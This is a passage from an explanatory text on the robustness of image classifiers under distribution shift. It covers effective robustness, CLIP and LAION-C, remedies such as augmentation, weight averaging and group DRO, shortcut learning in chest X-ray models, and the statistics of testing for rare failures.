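For a model with 80% accuracy on the original test set, this relation predicts 68.6% on the new one. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) reports similar relations on variants of ImageNet and on the satellite and wildlife images in WILDS. The relations held across network designs, training-set sizes and lengths of training. They were closest to linear when accuracy was plotted on a scale stretched near 0% and 100%. The pattern did not hold for some shifts, including the change of hospital in Camelyon17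 and several kinds of artificial corruption. In those cases, two models with equal accuracy on the original test set could differ greatly on the shifted images, so a developer could not use the original accuracy to choose the safer model.

The line also gives a fairer way to credit a method with robustness. A better model usually scores higher everywhere, so a higher score under shift may only reflect a higher ordinary score. Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness as accuracy under shift minus the accuracy that the line predicts:

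$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

Here β is the line fitted to ordinary models. Suppose it predicts 60% accuracy under shift for a model with 80% accuracy on ordinary images. If the model scores 70% under shift, it has 10 points of effective robustness. If another model scores 85% on ordinary images and 66% under shift, and the line predicts that 66%, its effective robustness is zero, even though 66% is higher than the 60% predicted for the first model.

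Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models on unmodified photographs that differed from the training images. Few did much better than their accuracy on the standard test set would predict. Models that handled artificially corrupted images well usually gained little on these photographs. Training on larger and more varied data helped in several cases, though not consistently.

A model can have high effective robustness and still be unsafe, because the measure doesn't show whether 70% accuracy is good enough. The prediction also requires results from other models on labelled images from the new conditions, so a hospital without such images cannot make it.

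### Did web-scale training solve the problem?

The image-caption encoder CLIP was much more accurate on some shifted datasets than its ImageNet accuracy would predict. It learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions and could classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labelled images. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford and colleagues compared it with a ResNet-101 that had the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.2%. CLIP scored 72.3% on ObjectNet and 60.2% on sketches of ImageNet classes, while the ResNet scored 32.6% and 25.2%. On ImageNetV2, where the shift is small, CLIP led by only about six points.

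CLIP does recognise more sketches and more oddly placed household objects, but researchers disagree about how it would handle images unlike anything in its training data. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images used to train open versions of CLIP, and easily found pictures with noise, blur, bad weather and compression damage. ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests how a model trained on these pictures handles unfamiliar images.

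Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran two experiments on how much CLIP's accuracy depends on training images that resemble the test images. In 2023 they removed the LAION images most similar to the test sets, until the remaining images were about as similar to those tests as ImageNet's training images are. CLIP models trained on the reduced data lost accuracy on some benchmarks but still performed well overall. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), they removed whole styles, leaving only natural photographs or only renditions such as drawings. CLIP then did much worse on the missing style.

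The two results are compatible because a model trained without the closest matches still has thousands of other drawings to learn from, unlike one trained without any drawings. Together they suggest that web-scale data teach a model to handle the kinds of variation the data contain, and that much of its apparent ability to handle new kinds came from having seen similar images in training. ImageNet accuracy is also a poor baseline for a model trained on other data. When Shi and colleagues (2023) also took into account accuracy on test images resembling CLIP's own training data, CLIP's effective robustness shrank.

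Training a model on the conditions it will meet is still useful to a developer. If a car will be driven in fog, it doesn't matter whether its model handles fog through some general ability or because the training data included plenty of it, but the difference does matter for conditions that nobody thought to include.

### LAION-C: distortions unlikely to be on the web

Li and colleagues built LAION-C to test models on images that even web-scale training sets are unlikely to include. They invented six artificial distortions with five intensity levels each and applied them to ImageNet photographs regrouped into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. Using 273 photographs per class, they produced over 130,000 test images. LAION-C was further from LAION than ImageNet-C was (about 70 against 40) by a standard measure of the distance between image collections.

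They tested 58 vision models and two vision-language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For comparison, 19 people in a darkened laboratory classified 600 images each. Each person saw an image for 2.5 seconds, then had two more seconds to click one of 16 icons. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five intensities. Its last column gives the highest score for each distortion among the models whose individual results the paper lists.

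| Distortion | Average human | Best human | GPT-4o | Best listed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures of similar colour | 50.8% | 58.0% | 42.8% | 53.6% |
| Image redrawn in bent vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 45.4% | 58.2% |
| Shifted strips and colours ("glitched") | 71.0% | 78.7% | 65.1% | 78.2% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark squares | 53.1% | 63.4% | 80.1% | 98.6% |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 54.2% | 81.0% |
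| Overlaid patches from other photographs | 29.1% | 35.7% | 36.5% | 53.4% |

The strongest model overall, from the EVA family, averaged 67.5%. The best human scores averaged 55.2%, GPT-4o 54.1% and a ResNet-50 19.9%. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best human observers on unfamiliar distortions, whereas a few years earlier people were far ahead. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current vision-language models can do.

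This is good evidence against the claim that modern models recognise only what they have memorised. But the human advantage disappeared mainly on the last three distortions, and two of those hide most of the object. At the highest intensity, the overlaid patches covered about 92% of the object on average. Li and colleagues suspect that the models were using the background that was still visible, which can fail badly in other settings. Models and people also often made errors on different images. Their agreement beyond chance was at most about 0.45, on a scale where 1 means identical patterns of error.

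The human comparison has limits too. Each participant saw only two of the six distortions, so about six people saw each one, and the "best human" average combines scores from different people. Participants also had little time and no practice with the distortions. A checkerboard of light and dark squares is a useful laboratory test, but it differs greatly from real conditions such as a snow-covered road.

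### Ordinary edits and real cameras in 2026

Recent encoders still lose accuracy after common image edits, though the losses are often modest. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four CLIP encoders and two from DINOv2, a family that Meta trained on 142 million images without captions. The researchers applied nine edits, including compression, blur and changes in brightness, and measured how far each image's features moved. They then measured the accuracy of the strongest classifier from each family, averaged over a range of edit strengths.

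CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.4% to 59.0% under frosted-glass blur but by only 1.1 points when the contrast changed. DINOv2, with a classifier trained on top, scored 86.6% on uncorrupted images and lost at most 4.4 points. The losses were larger on photographs of food, where simulated frost lowered CLIP's accuracy by 12.7 points and DINOv2's by 9.1. *SwordBench* (2026) also tested CLIP-type models on ImageNet-C and found that Gaussian and shot noise were the only corruptions that reduced accuracy consistently across its encoders.

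Accuracy on the edited versions of an image fell roughly linearly as the image's features moved further. A developer could therefore estimate which images are at risk before labelling them. Larger CLIP encoders were generally less stable than smaller ones, but the larger DINOv2 encoder was more stable than the smaller one, so using a larger encoder does not reliably improve stability.

Average accuracy also doesn't show what happens to individual images. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 photographs right and, after an edit, 78. It may have lost two correct answers, or lost twelve and gained ten. An answer may also stay correct while its confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.6. If the system accepts only answers above 0.8, it now rejects that answer, even though accuracy hasn't changed. The preprint *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs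 each image's results from before and after a change so that such cases are visible.

In their most practical experiment, they tested whether artificial corruptions, which are easy to apply, can predict failures with a real camera. They used 44 classifiers and photographs that researchers had recaptured from a screen or a print under many camera settings. For each original that a model classified correctly, they applied 18 artificial corruptions and averaged the probability the model gave the right class. They picked the 20% of images with the lowest average for physical testing. Under mild conditions, these images accounted for 67% of the failures on screen recaptures and 45% on print recaptures. Choosing images by the model's confidence on the original found 58% and 36%, and random choice would find about 20%.

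ImageNet-C-style corruption is still useful for deciding which real tests to run first, but it stops working when conditions get bad enough. Under the most extreme print conditions, the method's AUROC (the probability of ranking a random failure above a random success) was 0.51, barely better than chance.

### Remedies and what they gained

**Data augmentation** adds altered copies of the training images, with the labels unchanged, so the model has to learn features that survive the alterations. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2020) blends several randomly altered copies of each photograph and penalises the model when its predictions for different versions disagree. This lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C by about 12 points.

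Augmentation works best when the altered images resemble those met in use. Hendrycks and Dietterich review earlier experiments in which training on one kind of blur did not improve accuracy on others. When Li and colleagues trained a large model on the six distortions in LAION-C, its accuracy on the vertical lines distortion rose from 51.2% to 93.6%. They did this to show that the images were recognisable, and they warn against using such training to claim robustness. But an engineer who knows that a camera lens will get dirty has good reason to train on dirty-lens images.

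A related method changes the features directly. Liu, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP encoder on 20,000 images so that the features of a compressed image stayed close to those of the original. A second term in the loss kept the features of unedited images close to their old values. The encoder became more stable, and its ordinary accuracy barely changed.

Broader pre-training produced the largest gains, as the CLIP results show, but fine-tuning can undo some of them. When Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier to CLIP's features with ImageNet labels, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points while average accuracy under distribution shift fell slightly. Similarly, a hospital that adapts a general encoder to its own scanner may find that accuracy improves in its own tests but stays the same or falls elsewhere.

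**Averaging weights** reduces this cost. Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models*, take the weights from before fine-tuning and those from after it, and combine them number by number:

$$w = (1-\alpha)\,w_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,w_{\text{after}}$$

With α at 0.5, each weight is halfway between its old and new values. The mixture works because the two networks share a starting point and remain close enough, whereas averaging unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense. On five shifts derived from ImageNet, the method beat earlier approaches by 4 to 6 points, and it raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. The combined model is no slower to run. A newer approach in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) limits how far the model's outputs can drift during fine-tuning. The paper reports consistent gains on FMoW for four CLIP encoders.

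**Domain generalisation** uses training data from several known sources, or domains, such as three hospitals. Many methods train the network to use features that look alike in all of them, in the hope that these features will also work in a fourth. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a test suite of seven datasets called DomainBed and used it to compare fourteen algorithms under the same conditions. No algorithm beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one point on average.

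Earlier papers had often reported larger gains, partly because they compared new methods with weak baselines or used labels from the new domain to choose settings. The DomainBed result suggests that a developer with a limited budget should probably spend it on careful tuning and more varied data, such as images from more hospitals, before trying a special algorithm. It does not rule out a better method.

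**Adaptation at test time** adjusts a model to the images it receives in use, without labels. In the dusk example, a system could detect that all its contrast values had fallen by 30%, scale them back up and find the pedestrians again. Many networks have layers that standardise features using averages stored during training, and the simplest method replaces those averages with ones computed from the incoming images. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2021) also adjusts a small set of weights to make the model's predictions more confident. On ImageNet-C, replacing the averages alone reduced a ResNet-50's error from 59.5% to 49.9%, and Tent reduced it to 44.0%.

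Such methods need a varied stream of images. If a car spends two minutes behind the same lorry, the new averages reflect the lorry more than the light. Niu and colleagues found in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) that adaptation could make a model worse when it received few images at a time, several shifts at once or an uneven mix of classes. They proposed ignoring images that produce unreliable updates, which helped. Updates that make a model more confident can also reinforce its existing errors. A model that changes in use is no longer exactly the one its developer tested, so a safety-critical system would need limits on those changes and a way to return to the original weights.

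## Why do models rely on misleading cues?

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes the label correct. If most training photographs of boats show water, a model can label them correctly by detecting water, and it may then fail on a boat on a trailer. Fog and blur cause errors by damaging useful features, but a shortcut can cause errors even in a clear image, when the cue no longer predicts the label. Liu and colleagues call this a spurious correlation, a non-causal link in the training data that changes in the test data.

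### How average error rewards a shortcut

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it rewards any pattern that lowers that loss, whether it comes from the object or from something next to it.

The standard demonstration is Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and ducks, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land and about 180 show a landbird on water.

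A model that uses only the background classifies 95% of the training images correctly, but none of the mismatched birds. Its accuracy is 50% on a test set with equal numbers of matched and mismatched birds. Worst-group accuracy makes this failure visible. It is the model's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird type and background, in this case 0%.

Learning the bird's shape as well may not help. Suppose shape is hard to make out and indicates the right type 90% of the time, independently of the background. The odds are then 19 to 1 that the background indicates the right type and 9 to 1 that the shape does. For a gull in a forest, combining the two cues optimally gives odds of 19 to 9 for landbird, so the model follows the background whenever the cues conflict and still gets every mismatched bird wrong. If shape were 99% reliable, the odds would be 99 to 19 for waterbird, and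 the model would usually be right. Making the real cue easier to detect can therefore weaken a shortcut, even if the shortcut stays in the data.

Real networks do better than the background-only model, but not by enough. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 that averaged 97.3% accuracy on test images, with the groups weighted by their share of the training data, but only 60.0% on the worst group. It had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It had apparently memorised those images, which does little to help it classify new ones.

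### Animals in new places

The best-known example of a shortcut is a model failing to recognise a cow on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a commercial labelling service on three photographs of cows. The service labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. Three photographs are too few to prove much.

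The paper's main experiment used camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. Beery and colleagues chose 20 locations in the American Southwest, so that the species stayed much the same while the scenery changed. They trained a classifier on ten locations and tested it on new images from those ten and on images from nine others. Its error rate was 19.1% at the familiar locations and 41.0% at the new ones. Adding more images from the same locations barely helped.

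Cropping the images to the animals lowered the error rates to 8.1% and 19.6% and shrank the gap from 22 percentage points to 11. The background therefore seems to account for a good part of the problem, but not all of it. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differed between locations. Detectors, which only had to find the animals, lost much less, with mean average precision falling from about 77% to 71%.

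### Texture and shape

A model can also rely too heavily on one property of the object itself. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. They showed 1,280 of these images to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet. They used only source images that all four networks classified correctly, to make sure neither cue was too hard on its own.

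Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and between 17% and 43% for the other three networks. ResNet-50's top answer for the cat with elephant skin was "Indian elephant", at 63.9%.

Texture is a reliable cue on ImageNet, so training favours it. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects. The correct label was still among its top five predictions for 70% of ImageNet photographs.

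The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time and was more accurate under most distortions, though not under blur. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on the ordinary photographs raised it to 76.7%.

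### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained a model on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH together.

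On new images from Mount Sinai and NIH combined, the model ranked pneumonia cases above other cases with an AUROC of 0.931. Its AUROC was only 0.815 on images from Indiana, 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Combining the two sources had therefore made the model look better than it was at either.

The difference in pneumonia rates explains this. In nearly three-quarters of the possible pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of those pairs right without using any medical information. Zech and colleagues found that ranking by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network could easily learn this rule, because another network they trained to identify the source of an image was correct on more than 99.9%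 of images from the NIH and Mount Sinai.

To test whether models relied on the difference, they built five training sets with the same overall pneumonia rate (5%) but different rates at the two sources.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC on the same two sources | AUROC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
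| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This is strong evidence of a shortcut, because the researchers changed only how well the hospital predicted the disease. As the hospital became a better predictor, the model's results improved in internal tests but worsened in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that dataset had only 39 pneumonia cases, but they changed in the same direction in all four unequal sets.

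Using data from a single hospital would not necessarily avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency-department X-rays from ward X-rays without a mistake, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one set of images had inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

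### COVID-19 and the limits of outside testing

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) recreated this set-up with 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The resulting models lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images lost a similar amount when tested on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region. *Discovery of a Generalization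 Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) also found high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on new ones.

DeGrave and colleagues suspected that the model relied on the small markers radiographers place in the image to show the patient's left or right side, because the style of these markers differed between sources. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The model's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect.

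Testing at a new hospital would not expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues point out that a model could infer a patient's sex from the X-ray and use it to predict COVID-19, which might work at other hospitals too. Zech and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a model could detect the chest tube used to treat a collapsed lung instead of the collapse itself. The model might score well at every hospital and still miss patients in the emergency department who have not been treated yet.

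These COVID-19 models probably did little direct harm. DeGrave said their clinical use was likely to be rare or non-existent, since doctors usually rely on laboratory tests (Allen School (2021)). At least one of the models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether anyone used it on patients or only for research.

### Training for the worst group

If average loss causes the problem, one solution is to minimise something else. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) chooses the weights θ that make the loss on the worst group as small as possible:

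$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\,[\,\ell(\theta;(x,y))\,]$$

Here ℓ is the loss on one image and *P_g* is the distribution of images in group *g*. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.05 on matched birds and 2.0 on mismatched ones, and another has a loss of 0.3 on both. If 5% of birds are mismatched, the first model's average loss is about 0.15, so ordinary training would select it. Group DRO would select the second because its highest group loss is 0.3, compared with 2.0 for the first. The training program gives each group a weight, raises the weight of any group with a high loss, and updates the network to reduce the weighted loss. This adds less than 5% to the running time.

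Reweighting, a simpler approach, gives each group a fixed weight, usually the inverse of its share of the data. In Waterbirds, one waterbird on land then counts as much as about 62 landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues compared the three approaches on Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. In CelebA, the model must identify hair colour, and very few of the men are blond.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
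|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Reweighting | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Group DRO only works this well if the network can't memorise the training images. A network that fits every image has almost no loss on any group, so the method has nothing to correct. With standard settings, group DRO scored 41.1% on CelebA's worst group, the same as ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues prevented memorisation by stopping training early or strongly penalising large weights. Reweighting is less dependable than the table suggests, since it did slightly worse than ordinary training on the worst group in a text task.

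Both methods reduce average accuracy. On Waterbirds, group DRO raises the overall error rate from 3.0% to 6.5%, so it more than doubles the number of mistakes if conditions in use match the training data. That can still be worthwhile if mistakes on the rare group are the ones that hurt people, or if that group may become more common.

### Retraining the last layer, and models that disagree

In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that ordinary training often produces good features for the bird as well as the background. The error arises largely because the prediction head gives the background too much weight. They therefore kept the feature extractor fixed and retrained only the head on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. This takes far less computation than retraining the whole network,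 and on Waterbirds it roughly matched group DRO. Retraining the head can't help if the network never learned the relevant feature.

It can also fail if the rare group itself changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested several methods after altering the images within the smallest group. Last-layer retraining lost substantial worst-group accuracy on coloured digits. On Waterbirds, the researchers changed the mix of species, and most existing methods did noticeably worse, with the worst-group accuracy of one falling by about 35%. The paper's own method held up better, but the same researchers designed the altered tests. A high score on the original Waterbirds evidently doesn't guarantee a high score when different waterbirds appear in front of a forest.

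All of these methods need some images in which the shortcut and the label disagree. The early COVID-19 datasets had none, so there was no rare group to give more weight to. DivDis, which Lee, Yao and Finn proposed in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), is meant for such cases. It trains several prediction heads to get the labelled images right and to make independent predictions on a second, unlabelled set. One head might use the background and another the bird. A person then labels a few images on which the heads disagree and keeps the head that gets them right.

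DivDis needs unlabelled images in which the cues don't appear together, such as gulls on land. For COVID-19, that would mean X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from the same hospitals. The heads' predictions may also differ because of something irrelevant, in which case none of the heads is the one the developer wants.

### Someone has to name the cue

Group DRO, reweighting and last-layer retraining all require someone to decide which cue is misleading and label the groups. This is easy for Waterbirds because the researchers created the shortcut themselves. At Mount Sinai, someone would have had to notice the inverted colours before labelling images by them.

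The labels needn't be exact. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with the gender labels replaced by labels for lipstick and four largely irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the original worst group, compared with 86.7% with the right labels and 37.8% for ordinary training under the same settings. A rough idea of the shortcut can therefore help a developer a lot, but the developer still needs that idea to choose the labels.

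Other methods try to find the rare group automatically. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a model briefly, collects the training images it gets wrong, and trains a second model with more weight on those images. Because the first model learns the background quickly, its mistakes are likely to include many of the mismatched birds. The method still needs group labels, though for fewer images, because it uses worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels to choose settings such as how long to train the first model.

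Even those labels may be hard to use. Sagawa and colleagues added extra mismatched birds to the Waterbirds validation set to make comparisons stable. If the set had the same proportions as the training set, its roughly 1,200 images would include about 14 waterbirds on land, and a single mistake would change that group's score by about seven percentage points.

Without group labels, a developer can select the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class, for example on waterbirds as a whole. *Change Is Hard* (Yuzhe Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that this worked surprisingly well across many datasets. This method makes sense when a shortcut harms one class more than another, because that class's accuracy then falls. It is less informative when the mistakes are spread evenly across classes, or when the validation set contains too few mismatched images to affect any class's accuracy.

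### Do large pre-trained encoders still take shortcuts?

Larger models have reduced the texture bias considerably. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) reported that its largest model chose shape 87% of the time on the images with conflicting cues, compared with 96% for people and 22% for ResNet-50.

Backgrounds still mislead models. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested models on photographs of animals against common and uncommon backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. CLIP models were clearly less accurate on the uncommon backgrounds, while models trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CLIP, because the researchers had used a CLIP model to find backgrounds that caused errors. The results do show that training on web-scale data doesn't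 remove shortcuts, and may teach a model different ones.

More recent evidence is less direct. Li and colleagues suspected that models used the background in LAION-C, but they did not measure this. *WildIng* (2026), a study of wildlife recognition in different parts of the world, still tests models on the camera-trap photographs of Beery and colleagues, as well as on photographs from the African savanna. Vision-language models can make a related mistake by answering from what is usual instead of what the image shows. It is reasonable to assume that a new encoder has shortcuts until somebody has tested it on images that separate the likely cues.

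### Saliency maps as a check

A saliency map colours each part of an image by how much it influenced the model's output. DeGrave and colleagues used a method called expected gradients, which gradually changes a reference image into the one being examined and measures how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way. It then averages the results over many reference images. Their maps often highlighted the side markers, the image corners and the diaphragm, which radiologists don't normally use to assess COVID-19. The marker swap confirmed that the highlighted text affected the model's output.

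Maps are much less useful for a cue that covers the whole image. Zech and colleagues divided X-rays into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% confidence. The cue could have been a subtle effect of image processing or compression. A map that highlights the lungs would then look reassuring even if the model was responding to compression rather than disease.

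Some saliency maps also fail to reflect what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' trained weights with random ones and found that several methods still produced similar-looking maps. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained models with known shortcuts and tested whether explanation methods revealed them. The methods worked poorly when the user did not already know what to look for, especially with cues that are hard to see, such as a slight blur.

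DeGrave and colleagues argue that hospitals should require such explanations before they use a model. The later results suggest that a clean set of maps should not be taken as proof that a model is safe, though engineers can still use maps to decide what to test. An engineer who sees a highlighted marker can remove it, swap it or paste it into other images, and check whether the prediction changes.

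## Why are rare cases hard to learn and hard to test?

In Waterbirds, the researchers knew which groups were rare because they had created them, but nobody has a complete list of the rare situations on public roads. A mattress on a motorway, a horse and rider at dusk and a lorry carrying traffic lights all belong to the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. If there were 10,000 such kinds and a car met each of them once in a million miles, it would meet one every 100 miles on average.

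### Rare cases and difficult cases

A rare case can be easy to handle. A giraffe-shaped balloon tied to a lamp post is rare, but a car can drive past it. A crowded crossing is much harder to handle, even though it is common.

Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation*, measured rarity and difficulty separately. They trained a model to plan walking routes for robots, using about 500 hours of street-walking videos from 30 cities. In each episode the model receives five seconds of history and plans the next five.

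To measure rarity, their software recorded the objects in each episode, their rough positions and distances, and how the walker moved. Each combination *a* of these features received a score:

$$\text{score}(a) = \log\frac{N+1}{DF(a)+1}$$

*N* is the number of episodes and *DF(a)* is the number that contain the combination. The researchers searched 287,820 episodes, so a combination that appeared in half of them would score 0.7, and one that appeared in 100 would score 8.0. An episode's rarity is the sum of its combinations' scores divided by the square root of the number of combinations. The researchers called the top 5% of episodes rare.

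An episode counted as hard if the distance between the planned path and the walker's real path was among the largest 3%, either on average or at the last point. By this definition, 4.92% of episodes were hard.

Only 24.18% of the hard episodes were rare, and only 14.48% of the rare ones were hard. These percentages don't quite fit the definitions, because together they imply that about 8.2% of episodes counted as rare, not 5%. Depending on which figure is right, hard episodes were three to five times as likely to be rare as episodes in general, so rarity and difficulty are related. But most hard episodes were not rare. Groups of similar hard episodes included stops in dense crowds and encounters with scooters and cyclists, which are everyday events in a city, so collecting unusual scenes would do little to help with them.

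Difficulty also depends on the model, so a new model needs a new list of hard cases. "Hard" is relative, since the average error was 29 cm on hard test episodes and 9 cm overall.

### Four levels of corner case

Engineers often call unusual driving situations corner cases. One way to sort them is by how much of the camera's output a person would need to examine to notice the problem.

| Level | What is unusual | Example |
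|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The image signal itself | Low sun turns part of the image white |
| Object | A single thing in the image | A kangaroo, for a detector with no such class |
| Scene | The arrangement of familiar things | A fallen tree across both lanes |
| Sequence | The order of events over several frames | A pedestrian turns back to the kerb, then runs into the road |

The levels need different tests. Glare is easy to add to a photograph, but a sequence case requires video or a simulator. A check that examines one frame at a time can miss a sequence case because each frame may look normal. A case can also involve several levels, such as when a kangaroo jumps out of the glare of a low sun.

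### Why training gives rare cases little weight

Xia and colleagues write a model's average error as a sum over kinds of situation:

$$R(f) = \sum_z p(z)\, r_f(z)$$

Here *p(z)* is how often situation *z* occurs and *r_f(z)* is the average error of model *f* in that situation. A situation that occurs in one image in 50,000 adds at most 0.002 percentage points to the overall error rate, even if the model gets it wrong every time.

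Training has the same bias. Suppose a million training images include 20 of an overturned lorry, and the model's loss on each is 3. Those 20 images add 60 to the total loss. Lowering the loss on every other image by 0.0001 cuts the total by about 100, so training will favour that change even if the model learns nothing about overturned lorries. A large network may also memorise the 20 pictures, as the Waterbirds network apparently memorised its 56 waterbirds on land. And 20 pictures can't show an overturned lorry from every angle and in all weathers.

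**Reweighting** increases the influence of rare classes. Suppose a training set has 9,900 pictures of people on foot and 100 of people in wheelchairs. Sagawa and colleagues weighted groups in inverse proportion to their size. Applied to these two classes, the same method makes each wheelchair picture count as much as 99 of the others, so both classes contribute equally to the loss. In their hair-colour experiment, reweighting greatly improved accuracy on the worst group and slightly lowered average accuracy.

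The weights also amplify labelling errors, since a picture of a walking person mislabelled as a wheelchair user counts 99 times as much as one labelled correctly. The model will tend to answer as if half of all pedestrians used wheelchairs, although an engineer can correct for this with Bayes' rule. Reweighting adds no new information about what wheelchair users look like, so it is better to collect more pictures of them when possible.

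**Extra training on hard cases** uses images selected by the model's errors on them rather than by their class. Xia and colleagues continued training their model on different sets of extra episodes, then measured its average error on all test episodes and on a fixed set of hard ones.

| Extra training data | Error, all episodes | Error, hard episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 cm | 28.6 cm |
| Random episodes | 9.1 cm | 27.7 cm |
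| Hard episodes | 12.1 cm | 23.0 cm |
| Hard and random episodes | 9.3 cm | 21.7 cm |

Training on hard episodes alone made the model worse overall. Mixing in random episodes prevented this and gave the best result on the hard ones. The researchers had selected the hard test episodes by the original model's errors, so a retrained model could look better on them partly by luck. The small gain from random episodes suggests that luck had only a small effect.

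### How many trials without a failure are enough?

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of images, and each image is an independent trial. The probability of *n* images without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

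The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when *p* is small. If a system processes 10,000 images without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000.

By the same arithmetic, if something appears in one image in a million, testers need about 3 million images for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They learn very little from a single appearance about how the system handles it. To show that the system fails on fewer than 1% of such events, they need 300 appearances without a failure, which takes about 300 million images.

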